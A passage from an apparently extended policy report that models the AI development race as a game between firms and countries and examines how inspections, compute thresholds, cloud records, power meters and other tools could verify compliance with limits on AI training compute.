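For a given delay, the outcome usually depends on which of three ranges trust falls in, where trust is how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational. If trust is low, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it is intermediate, the firms may either stop immediately or race forever. If it is high, a firm would stop first rather than risk an endless race, so two rational firms probably stop. The intermediate range disappears when the average delay is below about 13 months. With a three-month delay, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 56 percent if each thinks the other is 8 percent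 likely to be rational, and at most half a percent if each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be.

Monitoring can't entirely replace trust. In this example, if each firm thinks the other is less than about 5 percent likely to be rational, they race forever even with instant detection. The threshold is low because racing is almost suicidal here, and it would be higher if racing were less dangerous.

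### Slowing down, and hidden models

Firms can slow down instead of racing or stopping for good. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, so the firms can avoid it by pacing, which means advancing together at speed g.

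Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows as it races, and β the rate at which its profit falls as its rival races. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. Pacing is then an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth each firm would get if both raced. Racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α, the profit growth a firm would give up by pacing while its rival raced.

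Suppose α is 50 percent a year, β is 45 percent and g is one half. If the hazard is below 2.5 percent a year, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. Between 2.5 and 25 percent, both are equilibria, and above 25 percent only pacing is. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, because the firms then give up less growth by pacing.

These thresholds assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. If a firm can hide a new model until release, it can build a lead that its rival can't close, because both have the same top speed. The table shows the longest lag between development and release at which pacing remains an equilibrium.

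| Hazard while ahead of safety research | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Under 2.5% a year | None |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is high enough, a firm holds back for its own sake, even when its rival could be hiding something. But in this version of the model, racing forever is also an equilibrium, whatever the lag, so a short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

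Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company. The commitment would have to cover unreleased models, because a firm already has its lead by the time it releases a model.

### Position and compliance

These results are consistent once we distinguish information about a rival's position from information about its compliance. Position means how capable the rival is or how much compute it has, and compliance means whether it has stopped or is keeping to an agreed pace. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, developers learn each other's position but choose their safety levels once, at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's choice. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh, a firm sees what its rival has done and can still respond.

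With m = 5 and no way to check each other's safety, the developers at 1.5 and 1.3 run a 58 percent risk of disaster. If a safe victory is worth 1 and anything else is worth nothing, the stronger developer expects 0.28 and the weaker one 0.14. Both would do better if both chose full safety, with expected payoffs of 0.73 and 0.27, but the weaker one could then raise its payoff to 0.44 by secretly cutting its safety level to 0.64. Knowing the scores does not prevent this, but being able to see the cut in time to respond could.

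A monitor could therefore try to report compliance without revealing to rivals how close they are, for instance by confirming that a training run is below a limit without saying how far below. This would work less well if the limit were so tight that everyone trained right up to it, because each developer would then know from the confirmation alone that the others had about as much training compute as it did. If the agreement later broke down, they would start the new race about even, which is when developers have the strongest reason to cut safety.

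## How much detection a limit on compute needs

Monitoring can deter A and B from secretly breaking an agreed limit on training compute if the chance of discovery is high enough that cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying. The chance needed depends on how tight the limit is and how the other side responds when it discovers a breach. The examples still assume a prize of 1,000, two equal rivals and r = 1, with amounts in billions of dollars.

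### The temptation to cheat

The following calculation is an illustration based on Tullock's formula, not a published result. A and B agree to spend L each. If both comply, each has an even chance of winning and expects to keep 500 − L. If B complies and A secretly spends x, A expects to keep 1,000x / (x + L) − x. The best choice of x is √(1,000L) − L, which leaves A with

(√1,000 − √L)²

If B finds out in time, it abandons the limit too, and each expects to keep 250, as in a contest without an agreement. Let q be the chance that B finds out in time. A complies if

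500 − L ≥ q × 250 + (1 − q) × (√1,000 − √L)²

| Limit on each developer, L | Complying pays | Best secret spending | Undetected cheating pays | Chance of detection needed, q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 350 | 237 | 375 | 20% |
| 100 | 400 | 216 | 468 | 31% |
| 50 | 450 | 174 | 603 | 43% |
| 10 | 490 | 90 | 810 | 57% |

Tighter limits need better monitoring because a small amount of secret spending raises the chance of winning more when the rival is spending little. If both rivals have agreed to spend 10, A can secretly spend 90 and win nine times out of ten. As the limit approaches zero, the required chance of detection approaches two thirds. Equal rivals save the most money under a tight limit, so they would most like the agreements that are hardest to enforce.

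A higher r makes a secret lead more valuable, but it also makes the open contest more expensive, so A loses more if B finds out. Under a loose limit the first effect is stronger, and at r = 1.25 the detection needed for a limit of 150 rises from 20 to 26 percent. Under a very tight limit a cheater is almost sure to win anyway, so the larger loss from getting caught matters more, and the detection needed for a limit of 10 falls from 57 to 54 percent.

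### Inspection games

Mathematicians call a model of this kind an inspection game. *Applications of Inspection Games*, by Avenhaus (2004), dates the first serious attempts to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of how to verify treaties. In a simple version, a state gains d from a violation that inspectors miss and loses b from one that they catch, both compared with complying. It complies if the chance of detection is above

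d / (b + d)

The values of d and b come from the contest. With a limit of 50, A gains 153 if it cheats undetected and loses 200 if it is detected, so the formula gives a required detection chance of 43 percent, as in the table. If sanctions made a detected cheater lose another 200, the required chance would fall to 28 percent. A government could fine a company that much, but no court has that power over two rival states, and a return to racing may be the only penalty available.

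Inspectors also need a reason to keep inspecting. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If every passenger paid, the inspectors would collect no fines and cost more than they brought in. If the operator then dismissed them, passengers would stop paying. So in equilibrium, some passengers always travel without a ticket.

An inspector can avoid this outcome by committing to a plan. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Compliance Quantified*, treat deterrence as something to calculate, along with the probability and timeliness of detection. Their chapter *Inspector Leadership* (1996) covers games in which the inspector announces its strategy in advance and the other side believes it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that if an inspector with a fixed number of visits can commit to its strategy, the other side complies for as long as visits remain. A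 limit on training would therefore need the prospect of another inspection until its last day.

The timing of visits matters as well as their number. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) models a nuclear plant that inspectors visit twice during the year before a thorough check at the end. The operator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected, and does best to start at the beginning of the year or right after a visit. If each visit has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and false alarms never occur, the inspectors should visit after three months and after six. A violation then lasts six months on average, whichever of those times the operator chooses. If the visits were evenly spaced, after four and eight months, a violation that started at the beginning of the year would last seven months on average.

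### An agreement with a clock

Whether six months is soon enough depends on how quickly a cheater can gain a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, working paper, November 2026) studies this for two countries that agree to pause research into more capable AI while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind the leader. If it secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to catch up, because about four fifths of its early progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and it has fewer left to pick up as the gap closes. Those 12 months are the response window, w, in which the leader can still answer.

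Each country's payoff depends on which of four situations it ends up in.

| Situation | Symbol | Payoff in Gan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | C | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | T | 3.2 |
| Both advance | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

These payoffs follow from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. For example, the payoff from a successful secret advance is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

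Monitoring has an intensity m, the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating. The chance that they catch it within the response window is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets R instead of T. Restarting is a credible threat because R is better than S, so the country that kept its word prefers racing to waiting. Cheating doesn't pay if

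m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln((T − R) / (C − R))

ξ measures how tempting a secret advance is. In the example it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme, and would have a 32 percent chance of discovering it within the window. Avenhaus's formula gives the same percentage, with d = 0.7 and b = 1.5.

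Each country must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. In the example, monitoring at intensity m costs each country 27 times m, and before that cost, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each than racing. So neither will accept an intensity above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. Combined with the deterrence condition, this limit means an agreement can hold only while the response window is at least 6.9 months.

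The window shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves. Gan assumes that each country's stock of compute keeps doubling every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later has more chips from its first day, so it catches up sooner.

| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
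|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, cooperation is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it expects from racing, so the countries would no longer agree to the monitoring that cooperation needs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8. A secret programme started then would not have time to catch up before the end of the 36-month pause that Gan considers. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

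A slow response also shortens the agreement, by about four months for each month of delay. Cooperation lasts only until month 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart its programme after a finding, and until month 10.9 if it needs two.

An inspection schedule that works early in the pause can also fail later. Suppose inspectors visit after three and six months of each year, as in the nuclear example. A follower that started right after the six-month visit would have six months before the year-end check. At the start of the pause, that check would come soon enough for the leader to respond. After two years it would come too late, because the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

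Agreements between closely matched rivals need more monitoring. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, the two countries could not reach an agreement.

An agreement can last longer if both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, because the pause becomes safer and therefore worth more to each of them. In Gan's example, cooperation then lasts until month 25.5. That is less than half of the five-year pause between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a research group.

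### How far to trust the dates

The minimum monitoring level in Gan's example is enough to deter secret advances, but 68 percent of them would succeed if attempted. Neither country attempts one in the model, because cheating is no better on average than complying. A government that misjudged the odds, or valued control more than its rival supposed, might still try one, and would probably succeed. To cut the success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to make 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

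Gan stresses that the payoffs are illustrative. Small changes to them move the dates. If strategic control were worth 5 instead of 4, the shortest workable window would lengthen from 6.9 to 8.1 months, and cooperation would end at about month 14.

The assumed risks also differ from those in Gan's own simulation of AI development, which gives a 2.3 percent chance of catastrophe for a full 36-month pause and 80 percent for a race. At those levels, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart isn't credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28 percent risk from racing, the countries gain less from cooperating and the agreement lasts about three days. The date of 18.9 months is therefore one of several very different results.

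What counts as a decisive advantage also matters. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes it. But in his simulation, a leader that waits out the full pause still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6. A secret advance by the follower is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to coerce the leader. The leader could also cheat, and its window is assumed to be 12 months. If a secret programme by the leader were instead decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, its window would shrink as compute grew, and cooperation would end at month 12.4.

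The main result, that the window shrinks, depends on compute growing during the pause. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. A pause might slow the growth, since companies that can't train new models have less reason to buy chips, though they would still want some to serve their customers. If the agreement also froze the stock of chips, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model would stop falling. A limit on chips could therefore keep a limit on training enforceable, but it would also restrict inference.

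Even when all of Gan's conditions hold, racing remains an equilibrium, so the two countries still have to trust each other enough to choose restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

### False alarms

Gan assumes that inspectors never accuse a country that is complying. Real inspectors might, for instance by mistaking a heavy load of customer requests for a training run. If a false alarm ends the agreement, a developer that complies can still lose the benefits of complying, which makes compliance less attractive.

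In the contest with a limit of 50, suppose a complying developer has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, after which both developers return to the open contest. Complying is then worth 430 on average instead of 450, and the chance of detection needed rises from 43 to 49 percent. The effect on how long the agreement lasts could be more serious. With one check a year and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm per check, an agreement that everyone obeyed would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years.

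A more sensitive test usually catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector does best to announce the lowest false-alarm rate at which the other side still complies. A lower rate would let too many violations through, while more false alarms would hurt both sides without improving compliance.

Avenhaus and Krieger found that false alarms have so little effect on the best dates for nuclear inspections that planners can ignore them. But in their model, the inspectors clear up each false alarm and the agreement continues. A false alarm about AI would do more damage if the other side responded by restarting a programme that it could not easily stop again. An agreement could reduce this danger by requiring a second inspection before anyone responds, but that inspection would use up part of the response window.

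### When inspections are themselves a threat

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring includes only the resources spent on it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this cost is usually negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. The information inspectors gather is a bigger problem, because evidence that a state is complying can also help its rival attack or out-arm it.

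In their model, one state may secretly arm, and the other may respond by attacking or by arming too. For an agreement to hold, inspections must reveal enough to make cheating likely to fail, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some imperfect level of monitoring would always be enough to support an agreement, however tempting cheating was. When they reveal more, the least monitoring that deters cheating may exceed the most that the inspected state can safely allow. Similar results hold when both states can arm.

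Their account of Iraq shows how serious the problem can be. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

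Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to agree on limits for land and air forces. Inspectors would have had to tell civilian from military aircraft production, and Britain feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40 percent of all military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how often this problem, rather than some other disagreement, prevented an agreement. According to an article from Perry World House, both sides must first be open to a deal in principle. The contest model gives one reason they might not be, since a leader with cheaper compute can lose from a moderate cap even when everyone obeys it.

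A large data center, like a warship, is hard to hide, so rivals may be able to check a limit on the number of centers from outside. But the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, much as an aircraft factory could make airliners or bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to restrict a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. A limit on what developers do with their chips may require inspectors inside the buildings, close to algorithms and trained models that a rival would like to copy. In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring ruled out an agreement from the start. The risk to secrets could do the same if a country considered it a loss equal to the cost of the inspections.

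### Replies to the security objection

One reply is that monitoring can deter cheating while revealing much less than everything. An example is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In the early 1980s, the United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but both governments came to see these as a threat to their military secrets. In later talks, American negotiators proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. They knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. The contest calculation also suggests that partial monitoring can be enough, since even a limit of 10 needs only a 57 percent chance of detection.

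Negotiators can also make a limit easier to monitor by setting it higher. Coe and Vaynman note that limiting a technically capable state to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few extra weapons matter less to a state whose rival already allows it many. In the compute contest, raising the limit from 10 to 150 likewise cuts the detection needed from 57 to 20 percent. But a looser limit saves less money and does less to slow a dangerous race.

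Better sensors help when they work from a distance. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on limiting strategic missiles succeeded in the 1970s, after similar talks had failed in 1964, because satellites let each side count the other's missile sites without entering its territory. Satellites would help more with a limit on data centers than with a limit on training, because they can't show what a chip is computing.

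A third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each is complying. In principle this removes the conflict between transparency and security, but both sides have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might refuse. An agreement between the United States and China that relied on a neutral inspector would also have few precedents. *Who Watches?*, an Uppsala University study of 99 verification arrangements in 31 agreements, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements that involved only two countries.

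## What monitors can measure

In Tullock's formula, a developer's chance of winning depends on its total effective compute relative to its rivals'. A monitor would therefore want to know each developer's total and how fast it is growing. Most laws instead count the operations used to train a single model. This count is easier to define and report, but it leaves out most of the compute a developer uses for research.

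### Thresholds in law

According to Tech Policy Press, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Commerce, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Other governments have kept or adopted similar thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect in January 2027.

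None of these laws forbids developers from crossing the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes thresholds as triggers for further duties, such as reporting, testing a model's capabilities and monitoring incidents. Thresholds suit that purpose because nobody reaches 10^26 operations by accident. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it averages 30 percent of that speed, 10^26 operations take 94 million chip-hours, which would cost about $190 million at $2 an hour.

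### How much compute each developer has

A threshold is little help in telling who is ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using for all purposes at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these estimates, again assuming that chips run at 30 percent of their top speed.

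| Developer | H100-equivalents, thousands | 90% interval | Share of the five | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% | 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% | 3.3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% | 3.9 |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 615 | 551–700 | 10% | 6.3 |

Any of the five developers could have passed 10^26 operations within a week by using all its chips, although OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI. If all this compute counted as effort and r were 1, each developer's chance of winning would equal its figure in the share column.

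The estimates are too uncertain to show which lab was ahead. In a contest between only Google DeepMind and OpenAI, DeepMind's chance of winning could be anywhere from 32 to 67 percent, depending on where each lab's compute falls within its interval. Google owns far more chips than DeepMind uses, and outsiders can't see how it divides them among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products.

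Compute grows so fast that old estimates are misleading. Epoch AI published these figures in September 2026, more than eight months after the date they describe. OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled in each of the two previous years, and at that rate it would have grown to about two and a half times its size in eight months. Electrical power is an imperfect guide to this growth because newer chips do more work per watt. Over those two years, OpenAI's power capacity rose a little under tenfold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its compute rose about 17-fold.

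### Experiments and final runs

Before a developer trains the model it will release, it runs many smaller experiments, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the research compute spending of OpenAI and two Chinese developers went to final training runs. They took the Chinese developers' total spending from share prospectuses and OpenAI's from an earlier estimate. For the final runs, they converted published or estimated operation counts into dollars.

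| Developer | Research compute, $ million | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 216 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |

The margins of error are wide. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent. The figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If experiments got half as many operations per dollar, a final run that took 10 percent of the spending would account for 18 percent of the operations.

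Even so, the final run is a poor measure of effort. If OpenAI and MiniMax spent the same amount on final runs, these shares would imply that OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much on research compute overall. With r = 1, OpenAI's chance of winning against MiniMax would be 50 percent if effort were measured by final runs, and 70 percent if it were measured by all research compute. MiniMax may need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders, although Z.ai, another follower, doesn't show the same pattern. In the model where the developer with the best idea wins, effort consists of experiments, and the final run only puts the winning idea to use.

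The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A monitor who counted only the final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down.

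### Training and serving customers

Monitors can't tell from a count of chips how much compute goes to training and how much to inference, and the split varies between developers and changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly equally between research and inference in 2025, but used a larger share for research in 2024.

Anthropic's accounts show roughly how it divides its spending on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27 percent went to serving paying customers. Free access to Claude took up to another $640 million, by the outlet's estimate. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and internal use. Internal use is hard to classify, because a model that writes code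 for Anthropic's researchers is doing inference but may also speed up work on the next model.

The split between research and other uses can change the apparent odds. If all the chips each company had at the end of 2025 are counted, OpenAI has a 59 percent chance of beating Anthropic when r = 1. If only research chips are counted, and they were half of OpenAI's chips and 62 percent of Anthropic's, OpenAI's chance falls to 54 percent. The 62 percent is the share of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending that did not go to serving paying customers, so it includes spending on some free users and overstates research.

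### Better algorithms

A fixed reporting threshold, like a fixed limit, becomes less strict as algorithms improve. At the 2.8-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assume, training that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A model of the same ability would then be below California's threshold and right at the European one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that, for this reason, regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can without a vote of the full Parliament.

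Revising a threshold accounts for improvements that everyone shares, but not for the advantage a developer gets from a secret algorithm. A monitor could infer that advantage by comparing a model's test results with the compute used to train it, but would need access to unreleased models and honest records of their training.

### What an audit would need

Some proposals would regulate how a developer divides its compute, for example by requiring a minimum share for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies one laboratory that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At full speed, the laboratory reaches the most advanced AI in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of losing control of it. Gan takes these risk figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,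 so they are assumptions, not forecasts.

If the laboratory raises the safety share to 14.8 percent by taking compute from its customers, the risk falls to 58 percent. If it concentrates the extra safety work early, with the same total loss to customers, the risk falls to 51 percent. The laboratory could instead take compute from capability research, but that would delay better models. In the main version of the example, taking compute from capability research results in a smaller loss once that research uses more than 64 percent of all compute.

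Anthropic's accounts can't show which side of that line the company is on. At least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that share includes free users, internal use and safety research. The company runs its chips as a single pool and doesn't plan their use by individual workload. Its estimate that about 6 percent of research compute went to safety is based on best-effort labels covering one week.

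An auditor would also have to find out what the safety work does. Research that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, in which case compute labeled as safety also counts as effort in the contest. Gan tests how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. In one of his main cases, the worst avoidable loss is 5.9 percentage points of extra risk. That loss drops to zero if the regulator learns beforehand whether safety work also advances capability, but learning whether safety research is unproductive does not reduce it.

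The White House accord of September 2026 provides for independent auditors to assess the signatories' internal controls. But it sets no compute aside for safety, so the auditors have no required allocation to check.

### The tools

To check a limit on compute, inspectors have to confirm that developers' declarations are true and that nobody is using a large amount of compute without declaring it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises its survey of the tools around these two tasks. An earlier list by Wasil and colleagues (2024) sorted methods by how much cooperation they need from the country under inspection, which also matters for protecting secrets.

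The table is a rough comparison. It draws on Baker and colleagues for the devices and for what staff can contribute.

| Tool | What it shows | How soon | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registries | How many chips each party has | When chips change hands | The size of its stock |
| Satellite images and building permits | Sites, construction, power supply | Often before a site opens | Little that isn't already visible |
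| Cloud providers' records | Chip-hours used by each customer | At each billing or report | Who is training, and on what scale |
| Site inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | At each visit | The layout of the site and its equipment |
| Power meters | Whether a site is training | Minutes to a day | Some clues about the model and hardware |
| Network taps and on-chip logs | What the chips are computing | Possibly during the run | Possibly models, data and code |
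| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Unpredictable | Whatever staff reveal |

### Counting chips and buildings

Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the computing power, electricity use and construction schedules of large data centers. Construction takes long enough that a rival can detect new capacity before it is ready, which helps monitor a limit on chips but not a limit on training.

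A registry could cover much smaller sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, has proposed that owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that a cluster can include separate machines working together over a network. MIRI wanted the limit to be high enough that no ordinary person would break it by accident, but low enough that unmonitored clusters could not be combined to train a dangerous model.

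A cluster of 16 H100s would need about 670 years to do 10^26 operations. MIRI's rule is therefore far stricter than a threshold on training runs, and it applies to the hardware people own, however they use it. Inspectors would have many more sites to check, most of which would have nothing to do with the contest between leading developers.

### Cloud providers' records

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their suppliers already hold useful records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The conversion is only approximate. Denain and Wu assume that the main part of training uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's top speed. At those rates, a bill for 100 million H100-hours could represent anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 1.2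 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the 10^26 threshold.

Operation counts also do not distinguish training from serving customers. A June 2025 RAND study by Moon and colleagues used a game model of this problem and found that cloud providers would have to combine the counts with other information about the customer and the work.

When a customer divides a job among several providers, each provider sees only its own share. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* concludes that providers could probably detect workloads that customers split to stay below a threshold. But *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that such detection depends on each provider correctly recognising training on its own chips. Training is easier to recognise because the step in which a model learns from its errors takes about twice as many operations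 as the step that produces an answer, and so uses more energy.

On-chip readings of power and activity, taken once a second, can identify training with 98 percent accuracy. Accuracy falls to between 43 and 87 percent when someone disguises the hardest workloads. Frequent errors would lead a provider to miss secret training runs or wrongly accuse ordinary customers.

Restricting cloud access to advanced chips can reduce what monitors learn. In May 2026, Congress was debating a bill that would let the US government require cloud providers to verify that buyers and end users were allowed to use these chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that leaving cloud access unregulated gave the government some insight into the work of Chinese technology companies. If a company loses its foreign supplier and moves to domestic chips, that supplier no longer records the company's computing use.

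### A meter on the power supply

Monitors can use a power meter without the cloud provider's cooperation and without trusting the chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method for detecting training with a meter on the cable that supplies a whole site. During a typical large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second. They use more power while computing than while communicating, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. When chips serve customers, requests start and finish at different times, so power use has no steady rhythm.

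The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or a slow component delays the others, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Kimpson and colleagues used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations where the operator made no attempt to hide, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

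A one percent false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use, because a site has 288 five-minute periods in a day and inspectors would get about three false alarms. Combining readings over a whole day solves most of this problem. With a day of readings and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective concealment Kimpson and colleagues found. If inspectors tested each day's readings at that rate, a single site would produce a false alarm about once every three years, and 30 sites about one a month.

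For a site whose operator has promised only to serve customers, this would be more than enough. The tightest limit in the earlier contest calculation, 10 for each developer, required a 57 percent chance of timely detection, and a one-day delay is very short compared with a response window of several months. But the meter works only where inspectors have installed it, and a government that planned to cheat would prefer a site the inspectors didn't know about. Deterrence therefore also depends on the slower tools for finding undeclared chips.

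The meter also can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, which matters if an agreement sets a limit above zero. Other machines with a similar rhythm can set it off. The frequency of the rhythm depends partly on the size of the model and the type of hardware, so a rival could learn something from even this simple reading. All the evidence is simulated, and Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of the power that inference uses, so the detection rates could be quite different in a real data center.

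### Devices and people inside the data center

To enforce a limit above zero, inspectors need to know how much training took place. Baker and colleagues describe an accounting method that could establish this. The operator declares what work its chips have done, and inspectors rerun part of it on a separate cluster that both sides trust. They then compare the total declared computing with an independent estimate of how much the chips did, for example from power meters. If the declared work accounts for only 80 percent of the estimate, inspectors have to find out what the other 20 percent was used for.

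Network taps, which record the data that chips exchange, and logs kept by the chips themselves could show much more. Logs offer the greatest transparency, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' manufacturer, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Taps could be added to existing chips, although the strongest versions need new hardware. Both could expose models and data, so Baker and colleagues want the analysis to happen on protected equipment that reports only the result. They expect a determined state could get around the technical tools until engineers solve a long list of problems.

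Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. In Gan's model of a pause, deterrence at the start requires 0.032 findings a month. If 100 people know about a secret programme, they reach that rate if each has about a 0.4 percent chance a year of reporting it. Two years into the pause, each needs a 0.8 percent chance. A state that watches its researchers closely might push the chance below the required level, and a small secret team would be harder to expose than a large one.

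Baker and colleagues count six largely independent sources of evidence: on-chip features, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Combining them can partly solve the problem of false alarms. As an invented example, suppose each source has a 40 percent chance of catching a violation in time and a 2 percent chance of a false alarm.

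| Evidence needed before a response | Chance of catching a violation | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 40% | 2% |
| Any one of six | 95% | 11% |
| Any two of six | 77% | 0.6% |

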